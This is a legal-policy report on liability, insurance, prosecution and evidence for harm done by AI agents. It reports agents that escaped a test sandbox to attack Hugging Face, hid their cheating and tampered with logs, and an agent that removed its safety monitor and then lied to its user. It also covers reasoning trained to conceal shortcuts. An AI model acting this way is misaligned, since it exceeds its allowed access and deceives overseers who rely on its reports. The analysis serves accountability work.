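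Negligence can work better than strict liability when a company cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Suppose an $8 million fix would halve the risk, and courts would treat a company that adopted it as careful. Under negligence, the company would spend the $8 million to avoid its entire $10 million expected payment. Under strict liability, the fix would only reduce the expected payment from $10 million to $5 million, so the company would not adopt it. The advantage of strict liability therefore depends on the defendant being able to pay.

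AI companies differ enormously in their ability to pay. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) uses $20 billion in damages as a practical test, because insurers could feasibly cover all or most of that. Alphabet, Google's parent company, made about $100 billion in profit in 2024 and could pay that amount. Most businesses that build agents on other companies' models could not. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) finds the problem particularly acute for AI legal services, which often come from young companies with limited funds. Individual users like Bird have even less. A large company can also put risky work into a subsidiary with few assets.

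Kahn's October newsletter also noted that Character.AI had filed for bankruptcy. Megan Garcia, who had sued the company over her son's death, had already settled, but people with unpaid claims against a bankrupt company usually have to share what is left with its other creditors. Some proposals would have agents post their own collateral, but a person or company would still have to provide the money.

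### Compulsory insurance

Governments often deal with judgment-proof defendants by making them buy insurance, as most countries do for drivers. If the company in the example had to insure against the full $10 billion, a fair premium would be at least $100 million. An insurer that could confirm the $30 million fix worked would charge far less, and the company would buy the fix. A $5 billion policy would also be enough to make the company buy the fix, because the policy would cost at least $50 million without it.

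Insurance works only if the premium depends on what the developer does. If every developer pays the same, insurance makes the problem worse, because a developer that skips the fix saves $30 million and the insurer pays for the disaster. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it by inspecting their customers and making them bear part of each loss.

The United States has insured nuclear power on this basis since the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each plant must carry private insurance, currently about $500 million. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors share the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. The law caps liability at that total, and Congress would have to decide how to handle any further losses.

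*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes similar rules for the developers of the most capable AI models. They would be strictly liable for catastrophic AI incidents up to a cap and would have to carry insurance. Nobody else would be liable, which would reduce litigation and keep premiums affordable. The cap would be well above what developers could pay from their own assets. With compulsory insurance, they would therefore have more at stake than under unlimited liability that ends in bankruptcy.

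The nuclear comparison has some weaknesses. The operators of more than 90 US reactors share the cost of an accident, while only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Five developers would each have to promise more than $3 billion to match the nuclear total. Making only the developer liable would remove a reason for deployers to be careful, so it makes more sense for catastrophes than for a deleted database. No accident has ever required the shared fund, so nobody knows how well it would work.

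Instead of relying on lawsuits, a government could pay victims from a fund without deciding who was at fault, an approach Haykel calls the "net". The United States has done this for vaccine injuries since 1988, after lawsuits drove some manufacturers out of the market. A small tax on each dose pays for the program. Such a fund could help people whose losses are too small to justify a lawsuit, but a flat tax would give careless developers no reason to improve. Haykel also discusses offering developers immunity from liability if they accept outside audits and disclose more about their practices. That might prevent some harms, but people who were still harmed would need such a fund to be compensated.

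No private insurer can cover an existential catastrophe. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* proposes that the government act as insurer of last resort and charge developers compulsory fees based on expert estimates of the risk they create. The paper acknowledges that a government could not pay for such a catastrophe either. The fees would still be useful because developers would pay them before any disaster and could reduce them by making their systems safer. The fees depend on the same uncertain probabilities as Weil's punitive damages, but experts would estimate those probabilities openly and in advance, rather than a jury estimating them after an accident.

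### Insurers as regulators

An insurer that might have to pay for an agent's mistakes has a reason to find out how carefully its customers run their agents. It can require tests, offer discounts for safeguards or refuse to sell a policy. Insurers have done this since the 19th century, when American steam boiler insurers sent engineers to inspect boilers, and fire insurers paid for the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories.

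Boilers changed slowly, however, and insurers soon had many explosions to study. An agent can behave differently after each update, and companies have published little about what agents' mistakes cost. If thousands of businesses use the same model, one flaw could also produce thousands of claims in a week, whereas boilers in different towns rarely explode on the same day. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* finds considerable potential for insurers to make the most advanced AI safer, but argues that this would require government intervention. One of its suggestions is a compulsory scheme that concentrates on catastrophes and encourages the industry to form a specialized insurer.

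### What insurers were selling

Much of the insurance that covers AI in 2026 was not written for AI. Insurers call this "silent AI", because the policy neither includes nor excludes the risk. For example, a doctor's malpractice insurance may cover a mistake the doctor made by relying on AI. Douglas cites a report that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI is in such policies. In a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher, one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already suffered losses linked to AI.

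Some insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies, effective January 2026. Most agents run on generative models, so if a business's insurer adopts the broadest of these exclusions, the policy may no longer cover injuries or property damage that the business's agent causes.

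Lior, who also advises the insurer Relm, does not expect exclusions to spread as they did in the early years of cyber insurance, because AI has too many uses. She would prefer insurers to adapt their existing policies, but thinks they will probably do so only after a large loss. Meanwhile, many businesses may not learn whether their policy covers an agent until they make a claim.

In 2025, the Canadian company Armilla and insurers at Lloyd's of London began offering a policy that covers legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The policy is better suited to a chatbot whose accuracy falls from 95% to 85% than to an agent that works normally for months and then deletes a database. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a San Francisco startup that launched the same year, combines insurance for agents with audits against its own safety standard, AIUC-1.

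Both kinds of policy mainly protect the businesses that choose to buy them. Someone harmed by a company's agent usually has to establish that the company is liable before its insurer will pay. If the law requires proof of carelessness, a careful company's insurer has no reason to pay the victim.

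## Criminal intent and enforcement by governments

Hugging Face's chief executive decided not to sue OpenAI, and the stranger on the gym's waiting list lost too little to justify hiring a lawyer. A government can act even when no victim sues. It can prosecute a person or company for a crime, or sue in the public's name for penalties and court orders. A conviction has heavier consequences than losing a civil suit, but criminal law usually requires a guilty mind, and prosecutors may be unable to find one when an agent does something that no person wanted or knew about.

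### What prosecutors have to prove

Most crimes require both a forbidden act and a mental element, called mens rea. The Model Penal Code of 1962, which many US states have drawn on, defines four levels of mens rea. Suppose a company's AI agent deletes a rival's files. The company's owner acted purposely if she wanted the files gone, and knowingly if she was practically certain the agent would delete them. She was reckless if she was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and went ahead anyway, and negligent if she missed a risk she should have noticed. Few serious crimes can be committed through negligence, and those that can usually require much worse carelessness than a civil claim does.

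Sokhansanj (2026) writes in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* that hacking law assumes a human intended the break-in. When an employee breaks into a server, that person both commits the act and intends it. At Hugging Face, the agents carried out the attack, and nobody at OpenAI knew about it until later. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) contrasts this with earlier AI hacking, in which criminals told the software what to attack and people stayed involved.

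At a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026, Georgetown University law professor Paul Ohm said that if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the July incident, they would read like an indictment that included a confession (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). If an employee had been responsible, the company could also face prosecution, because US federal law holds companies criminally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work and at least partly for the company's benefit. An agent commits no crime, so this rule does not make its developer liable. Vicarious liability in tort fails for the same reason.

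### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. It covers practically every computer connected to the internet. Four of its offenses could fit a break-in by an agent:

| Offense | What the defendant must do deliberately | Mental state required for the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining information | Access a computer without authorization | None |
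| Damaging a computer with code or commands | Send the code or command | Intent to cause damage |
| Reckless damage | Access a computer without authorization | Recklessness |
| Damage and loss | Access a computer without authorization | None |

A defendant who was careless about the harm can be convicted, but only if they first did something deliberate. The blog post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* concludes that "there's no such thing as negligently hacking someone".

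The Justice Department also tells its prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorized. This requirement comes from the department's charging policy, which it could change, although Johnson presents it as part of the law. The policy matters most for Anthropic's cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's staff told models to break into computers, but they thought the targets were practice systems, so they did not know they lacked permission.

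Leonard Bailey, who used to head the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider CFAA charges for these hacks under the current statute. Other lawyers see possible routes to a conviction, but each has problems.

### Recklessness

*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026), by three lawyers at Ballard Spahr, argues that OpenAI's conduct could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk, because the company knew its models were good at hacking, switched off some safeguards and left a path to the internet. It cites *United States v. Morris* (1991), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across thousands of computers and did far more damage than he expected. It also cites *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which a court let a car owner sue under the CFAA over a remote software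 update that caused unintended damage.

The Morris and Porsche cases are useful precedents where nobody intended the damage, but both involved deliberate access to other people's machines. Morris wrote his program to enter computers he had no permission to use, and Porsche chose to send its update to customers' cars. But OpenAI meant its agents to stay in a sandbox. Recklessness about whether they would get out does not satisfy a statute that requires intentional access, so a case under such a statute would probably fail before a court considered the damage.

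Cohen and colleagues advise companies to document each decision to reduce safeguards, because a careful risk analysis can rebut a charge of recklessness. But the same document could help the prosecution by proving that the company was aware of the risk.

### What a company knows

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did this could say it had not known this could happen. On this view, a company that lets it happen again does so knowingly.

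Prosecutors might also combine what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller checks at once, and the bank did not report the withdrawals as the law required. The appeals court let the jury combine what various employees knew and treat the total as the bank's knowledge. Combining what one OpenAI team saw in May with what others found in early July might show that the company knew its agents could escape.

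But knowing that agents might break into something is different from knowing that they are breaking into Hugging Face. At the rate Anthropic found in its July search, a company that launched another 100,000 test runs could expect break-ins in about four of them, and at least one would be almost certain. Criminal courts rarely treat such statistical certainty as knowledge. A construction firm that builds a hundred towers can be fairly sure that some workers will die, but prosecutors do not charge it with knowingly killing them. Even if a court accepted statistical knowledge, most of the offenses in the table require intentional access, and intent is harder than knowledge to piece together from people who each had part of it.

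Australia's federal criminal code is more flexible on this point, because a company can be at fault if its corporate culture tolerated or led to the offense. This could be relevant to the Medicare breach. But prosecutors would still have to attribute the act itself to the company through its employees, agents or officers, and it is doubtful that "agents" includes software.

### Using an innocent agent

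A person who tricks a child into carrying stolen goods out of a shop is guilty of the theft, although the child is not. US federal law applies the same principle to anyone who "willfully causes" an act that would be a crime if they did it themselves. This easily covers a criminal who tells an AI agent to steal from a bank's customers. An executive order that President Trump signed in June 2026 directs the attorney general to prioritize cases of this kind, including those where people use agents to get data for a crime.

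FBI director Kash Patel told Congress in September that the bureau should pursue people who create models in order to commit crimes. According to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), an Associated Press story, he suggested that the FBI would limit its scrutiny to such models. OpenAI and Anthropic would not fit that description, because neither intended the break-ins.

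A person can also form the required state of mind while an agent is working. A user who learns that an agent has broken into a booking system and tells it to carry on intends whatever unauthorized access follows. Andrew Bird did the opposite when he told his agent to put the stranger back. OpenAI's staff would have been in much more legal danger if they had noticed the attack on 11 July and let it continue.

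### Crimes without a criminal

Some commentators would treat the model as having the criminal intent. The post *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?* objects that this amounts to making the agent a legal person, but a court could attribute a system's apparent intentions to a company without giving the system legal status, as Gervais and Nay propose. A stronger objection is that the company would be punished for a plan that none of its people had made or noticed. That might be acceptable if the penalty is a fine, but hardly if it is prison for an executive.

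Gabriel Weil, the law professor who proposed punitive damages for near misses, warned that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law", according to Stanciuc. This seems right about criminal law when an agent does something unexpected and its developer learns of it only afterwards. But it is too broad as a claim about all liability, unless the developer was also careful. Ohm, more precisely, sees the gap mainly in crimes that require human intent, and told senators that negligence, product liability and consumer protection law might still apply, as Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*.

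### The AI Agent Accountability Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, have proposed amending the CFAA to close this gap. Hawley's press release of 1 October, carried by Targeted News Service, "announced" their proposed AI Agent Accountability Act, while Graham (2026) wrote in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* that they had introduced it.

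The bill treats people who run agents differently from those who build them. The Taiwanese news report *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026) describes operators as liable if they know that their agent will recklessly cause damage or loss through hacking. This description mixes knowledge with recklessness, and oddly calls the agent reckless. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) more simply describes users as liable for reckless deployment. On either reading, Bird would probably not be liable, since nothing suggests he was aware of a serious risk that his agent would attack the gym's software.

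Under the bill, a developer would be criminally liable if it knew, or should have known, that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable safeguards against this. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so the bill would make some careless developers criminals. Developers of leading models now know that their models can hack, so the dispute would be about whether their safeguards were reasonable. That is also the hardest question in a negligence claim, and prosecutors would have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the safeguards were not reasonable. A developer could also argue that the law gave no fair warning of which safeguards were enough. Congress could reduce this problem by listing minimum safeguards, such as isolating tests from the internet.

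Under the bill, operators and developers would face criminal and civil liability, and the US attorney general and state attorneys general could prosecute them. Murphy said executives could go to prison. The Constitution bars Congress from applying new criminal penalties to past conduct, so nobody could be convicted under the bill for the attack on Hugging Face. Bailey doubted that changing the statute would help much, because hacking laws are supposed to be technology-neutral.

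### Divisions at the Senate hearing

Hawley chaired the hearing on 30 September, the day before he announced the bill. He compared AI to other products and argued that "if you break it, you pay for it". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declined to attend. The company said it had received the invitation only the Friday before.

Hawley's party mostly disagreed with him. Rick Scott and Joni Ernst stressed competition with China, and Ernst warned that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, shared some of this concern, but his colleague Ruben Gallego doubted that a government that tightly controls the internet would let agents operate unchecked. The argument about China is stronger against a pause than against Hawley's bill, which would not stop anyone from developing AI. The bill could still slow American companies if the threat of prison made them much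 more cautious.

Other Democrats wanted rules that apply before any harm occurs. Andy Kim argued that voluntary commitments were not enough, and Richard Blumenthal promoted a bill to have the Department of Energy test advanced AI. Such rules would do more than criminal penalties to prevent unintended harm, because prosecutors act only after the harm has occurred.

Ohm recommended strict liability when agents cause physical injury, death or damage to critical infrastructure. According to LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*, he also suggested letting victims sue AI developers and deployers under the CFAA. Victims can already sue under the act, but they have to show a violation, which again raises the problem of intent. The act also rules out claims for negligently designed software. Ohm's proposal would therefore help victims of agents only if Congress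 changed both rules.

### California's case against OpenAI

Governments can avoid having to prove criminal intent by bringing a civil case. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, brought one against the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims, and its contents remain allegations unless OpenAI admits them or the state proves them.

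**Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. To prove that a practice was fraudulent, the state has to show that OpenAI's statements were likely to deceive the public, but not that anyone at OpenAI meant to deceive. According to the complaint, OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight, while it broke its own policies and missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped. California can therefore use these assurances against the company even if nobody foresaw the attack on Hugging Face.

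The complaint also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. This allegation supports the claim that OpenAI's practices were unfair. OpenAI has accepted that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner, but that is much weaker than an admission that it knowingly endangered the public.

A **public nuisance** interferes with rights that a whole community or many people share, traditionally by something like blocking a road or polluting a river. California argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the internet. In 2017, a California appeals court accepted a broad version of this theory and held paint companies liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was hazardous. The companies could be liable without knowing which children the paint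 would poison, which is probably why the complaint dwells on OpenAI's knowledge of the general danger.

Courts elsewhere have resisted such claims. In 2021, Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to treat a drug company's marketing of opioids as a public nuisance, partly because it feared that manufacturers' liability would have no clear limit. OpenAI could also argue that there is no longer a nuisance to stop. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that OpenAI has said it is isolating its tests more strictly, restricting internet access and adding monitoring. California will probably answer that the company gave similar assurances before July.

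### Eighty incidents and 27 disclosures

According to the complaint, OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. These counts do not measure how serious the incidents were, and an agent that briefly reached a forbidden website might count the same as one that attacked a company.

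California also alleges that OpenAI refused to provide details of all the incidents. Bonta's office served an investigative subpoena on 30 September, and says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. If the allegation is true, even a state with legal power to demand records struggled to get them, and an ordinary victim would probably struggle more.

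The complaint says that OpenAI claims to have discovered its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it about the attack. This is open to doubt, because in OpenAI's published account, an internal alert on 19 July led its staff to the connection.

### What California wants

The state is asking the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices and end the alleged nuisance. It also seeks restitution, any profits from the violations, and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant.

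The penalties could be small or very large, depending on what counts as a violation. If each of 80 incidents counted once, two defendants would owe a total of $400,000, a minor expense for a company of OpenAI's size. If the court counted every misleading statement that reached a customer, the total could be far higher. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, calculated from the number of communications.

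Restitution returns money that a company has taken from people, so it is unlikely to pay for Hugging Face's repairs. The court orders matter most for preventing another attack, because a judge could require OpenAI to run tests in isolation or report regularly to the state, and could punish it for disobeying.

OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri complained that California was targeting one company for a problem that all the leading AI developers had found in their own models. He pointed to OpenAI's technical report, the independent investigation and the company's new safeguards, and said OpenAI would keep working with Bonta's office. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) and *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) both report his statement. His complaint is fair as a criticism of enforcement policy,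 but it is a weak legal defense because other companies' failures do not make OpenAI's assurances accurate. On 23 November, *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (The News International, 2026) reported Bonta's latest comments on the suit but no ruling.

### Other lawsuits and investigations

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, the public interest group that sued OpenAI in September, relies on California's computer-access law. It wants an order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and is not asking for money. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit", Liu reports. The California law punishes people who *knowingly* access data or computers without permission, so the group may face the same obstacle as a federal prosecutor, which Bonta's two claims avoid.

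Fifteen other states have taken a smaller step by sending OpenAI a letter, described in the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. They told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect employees who report wrongdoing, and stop the tests that led to the breach until it can show they are safe. They also suggested that OpenAI may have violated consumer protection and privacy laws. The letter cannot force OpenAI to stop testing, but it would make any later loss of evidence much harder to excuse. The announcement says that OpenAI "released" the model, although the attack happened during an internal test.

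States can also pursue executives without charging them with a crime. In June, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI over harm from ChatGPT and asked the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable for conduct the state calls reckless and willful. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the state seeks up to $10,000 per violation. The suit concerns a chatbot, but states could take the same approach to other AI systems, including agents.

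### The federal position

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has also opposed giving AI companies the exemption from liability that he said they were asking for. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had no plans to regulate AI but would investigate anyone in the field who broke criminal law.

This policy relies on laws that may not cover harm nobody intended. If hacking law requires intent, a promise to enforce it will not deter a developer whose agents misbehave unexpectedly. Private lawsuits could fill some of the gap, but many of the victims in 2026 lost things for which courts award little or nothing.

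The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has a broader power to act against unfair practices, and it does not need to prove intent. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. Some experts told Johnson that the FTC could fine developers for agents' hacks on this basis. However, it generally cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on unfair practices. It would normally have to obtain an order first, and could then seek penalties if the company disobeyed it.

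The FTC can also treat a broken public promise as deceptive. On 29 September, AI executives signed a White House document that calls for "layers of controls and audits" at their companies. Trump called it "morally binding", which suggests it has no legal force of its own. But a company that advertised its compliance and then ignored the commitments could face a deception claim.

On 9 October, after Anthropic revealed the false tip to the Philadelphia police, the White House's AI task force said that companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and repair any harm. Eastland reports that the task force threatened unspecified consequences. It cannot create a legal duty for private companies without a statute or a rule that a statute authorizes, and Ohm told the Senate that current law does not require AI companies to report when someone hacks or misuses their most advanced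 models. The administration can still pressure companies that want government contracts or favorable policies, so the demand may have some effect even if no court would enforce it.

### Reporting duties in state law

Ohm's statement needs a qualification, because California already requires some reports. Under its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since 1 January 2026, developers of the most powerful models must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, compared with the $2,500 in Bonta's case.

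The act avoids the problem of intent. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model that, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be a crime such as theft if a human did it. But the definition covers only risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The deletion of PocketOS's database, the visa applications and the false police tip would all fall outside these definitions.

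The Hugging Face attack is a closer case. A developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Chris Painter, METR's president, testified that the agents spent days hiding their cheating and tried to interfere with logs. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests might not apply. OpenAI could still dispute that the behavior showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

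New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for large developers to report a safety incident after determining that one has occurred. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, too late to apply to any of the 2026 incidents.

These reports go to the state, and California exempts them from its public records law, so a victim might still have to wait for the developer to disclose what happened. Confidentiality probably makes companies more willing to report, but they still have a reason to hesitate, because if another incident occurs, each earlier report is evidence of what they already knew.

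## Finding out what happened and dividing responsibility among several parties

A regulator may learn from a company's report that an agent went wrong, but a victim who wants compensation has to prove it. Suppose a gym customer finds that her place in a class has disappeared, and nothing on her screen shows that an AI agent was involved. She has to identify the agent, connect it to a person or company, establish what it did, and convince a court of how much blame each party behind it bears. Her claim can fail at any of these steps even if the law entitles her to compensation.

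### Linking an agent to a person

*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed that each agent carry a unique identifier that links its actions to its user, developer and deployer. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed that the identifier refer to an instance, which is roughly one user's session with a system. An investigator would often learn very little from the model's name. Andrew Bird's agent and the one that deleted PocketOS's database, for example, reportedly ran on the same model.

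Chan and colleagues compare an agent's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that plane's maintenance record. An agent's ID could lead to its developer's safety tests, earlier incidents and, if another agent created it, that agent. But someone could alter an ID on its way to a website, forge one in a reputable company's name, or attach a genuine one to a different agent. Encryption and digital signatures already protect well against alteration and forgery. Preventing someone from misusing a genuine ID also requires a reliable link between the ID and what the agent sends.

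The gym customer cannot sue software, so an ID that leads only to software does not help her. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes "identity binding", in which someone verifies who a person or company is and links that identity to the agent. It would work like a license plate. Anyone can write down the number, but the owner's name can stay private unless someone needs it for a purpose such as legal action.

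Knowing whose agent it was does not settle who is liable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem the "legal attribution gap". Current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for it or whether the person who gave the permission had any right to do so. For instance, if an employee runs an agent on a colleague's login, the records point to the colleague.

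Blycha and colleagues want a registry that ties every AI system to at least one identified person or company, and software that checks an agent's actions against legal terms written in code. They are promoting their own design, and they go too far in claiming that courts will be "overwhelmingly inadequate" to trace the evidence without something like it. A registry would help victims by giving them someone to sue, but liability depends on what each party knew and did, which a court can only decide afterwards.

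Identifiers also work best for agents that are behaving well. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had good reason not to present an ID. Websites could refuse to deal with unidentified agents, but Chan and colleagues' 2024 paper recommends only milder measures, such as limiting how many requests these agents can make. In November 2025, the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found it too early to tell whether identity systems would work at scale.

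The Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would push organizations to adopt them. According to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, introduced it on 9 September with Mike Lawler, a New York Republican. The standards agency NIST would have to explain how organizations can find every agent on their systems, verify who built and runs it, and cut off its access. Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* adds that NIST would have a year to write the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs. The standards would be voluntary for most organizations, though federal contractors would be under pressure to comply.

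The bill would mainly help a company discover agents that its employees or suppliers had installed. It would be less help to a stranger harmed by one of those agents, although she could ask for the company's inventory of agents in a lawsuit. Like the AI AGENT Act, it will lapse unless Congress passes it this session.

### Proving what the user allowed

Once the gym customer knows whose agent cancelled her place, the agent's user can reply that he never authorized it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a digital credential that would help resolve such disputes. A website could use it to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, which person the agent represents, and what that person has allowed it to do. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0, the standard people already use to let an app read their calendar.

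The credential can also prevent harm. An agent may misunderstand or ignore a user's ordinary-language instruction to spend no more than $500, but if the limit is in the credential, the payment service can reject a larger purchase. After an incident, the credential would be evidence of what the agent was authorized to do. In Bird's case, exactly what he had asked his agent about the waiting list would have mattered much less if a signed permission had limited the agent to bookings in his own name.

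But a credential helps only if the website enforces it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), a survey, notes that delegation records support decisions about access, while services have to enforce the limits. The gym's software did not check who was cancelling whose place, so it might have ignored a limit in a credential too. At PocketOS, a perfect record of permissions would show that the agent's token technically allowed it to delete the database, but not that anybody wanted it to.

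### Who keeps the records

The next step is to reconstruct what the agent did. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build agents to log their inputs, the tools they use, the results, and their reasoning, including plans they rejected. Many organizations already use software to monitor their agents, but *Auditable Agents* (2026) found that these tools did nothing to establish who was responsible or to protect the records from changes. In its tests, checking each action before it ran took less than ten milliseconds and also produced a tamper-evident record, so the added delay is a weak excuse for not keeping one.

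In a typical tamper-evident log, each entry contains a mathematical fingerprint of the one before it, so if someone changes an old entry, it no longer matches the fingerprint in the next. This exposes edits, but *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) stresses that no such protection can reveal an event that nobody recorded. To find out whether anything is missing, an investigator has to compare the agent's log with a record that the agent does not write.

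Zhao imagines a firm that says a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. An auditor compares the agent's own log with the permissions issued by a separate server and the emails delivered by the mail system. For one email, all three records match. The user approved it at 10:02:11, and it went out four seconds later to the right address with the right attachment.

For another email, the agent's log has an entry for the user's click to confirm, but the server has no record of a permission. If the server's records are complete, the firm's claim is false. For a third email, the firm lost the server's log for that hour when it moved its files, so nobody can tell whether the user gave permission. Even complete records would not show whether the user had read the email before approving it.

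Hugging Face had its own logs of the July break-in, so it did not depend entirely on OpenAI's account. An individual victim rarely has such records. Her best hope is often a court order for the logs of the gym, the software company and the model's supplier, each of which may have recorded a different part of the event.

### What an agent's own account is worth

The simplest way to find out what an agent did is to ask it, and sometimes this works. Bird's agent told him truthfully that it had cancelled a stranger's place. But according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent that OpenAI was using in October 2026 removed a safety monitor during a routine programming job and then "falsely claimed to the user that it had not removed the monitor". The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) identifies the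 model as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation yet, though the agent might only have been too persistent in doing its job. The reason matters less to a court than the fact that the agent gave the user a false account of its actions. OpenAI needed evidence other than the agent's own statements to know that the account was false.

The reasoning that many models write out before they act may be better evidence, because they produce it before anyone asks for an explanation. METR relied on it heavily to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. Notes that an agent writes for its own later use can be valuable for the same reason. *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack* (Stan, 2026) reports that the state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve notes an agent had left itself about escaping its controls.

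Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative. If a developer penalizes a model whenever its reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model might learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. An investigator who read only the reasoning would conclude that the model was behaving better than it was.

If courts and regulators punish developers whenever an agent's reasoning contains something incriminating, they will give developers an incentive to train agents to write reasoning that looks innocent. It would be safer to base penalties on what the agent did and on whether the developer kept records.

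US federal courts would probably not exclude an agent's account as hearsay, because their hearsay rule covers statements by people. They would still have to decide whether the account was reliable. In August 2025, a committee of the federal judiciary published a proposed rule that would hold machine-generated evidence to the standard for expert testimony when no expert presents it. An agent's explanation of its own motives probably could not meet that standard at present. An agent's account can help investigators decide which logs to look at, but it should not outweigh the logs.

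### Dividing the damages

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through a stop sign and hit a parked vehicle, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee settled with Angulo and with Benavides's family. Angulo and the family also sued Tesla, and in August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found the company partly responsible.

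In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the jury set compensation at $129 million and assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, making Tesla's share about $42.6 million. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, which brought Tesla's total to about $243 million. Tesla argued that McGee was entirely to blame because he had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said after the verdict that it would appeal.

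The percentages matter because Florida uses **proportionate liability** for most claims of this kind, so each party pays only its own share. Under **joint and several liability**, the victims could have collected the full $129 million in compensation from Tesla, and Tesla could have tried to recover $86.4 million from McGee. Few drivers have that much money. If McGee could not pay, the victims would bear the loss under Florida's rule, while Tesla would bear it under joint and several liability.

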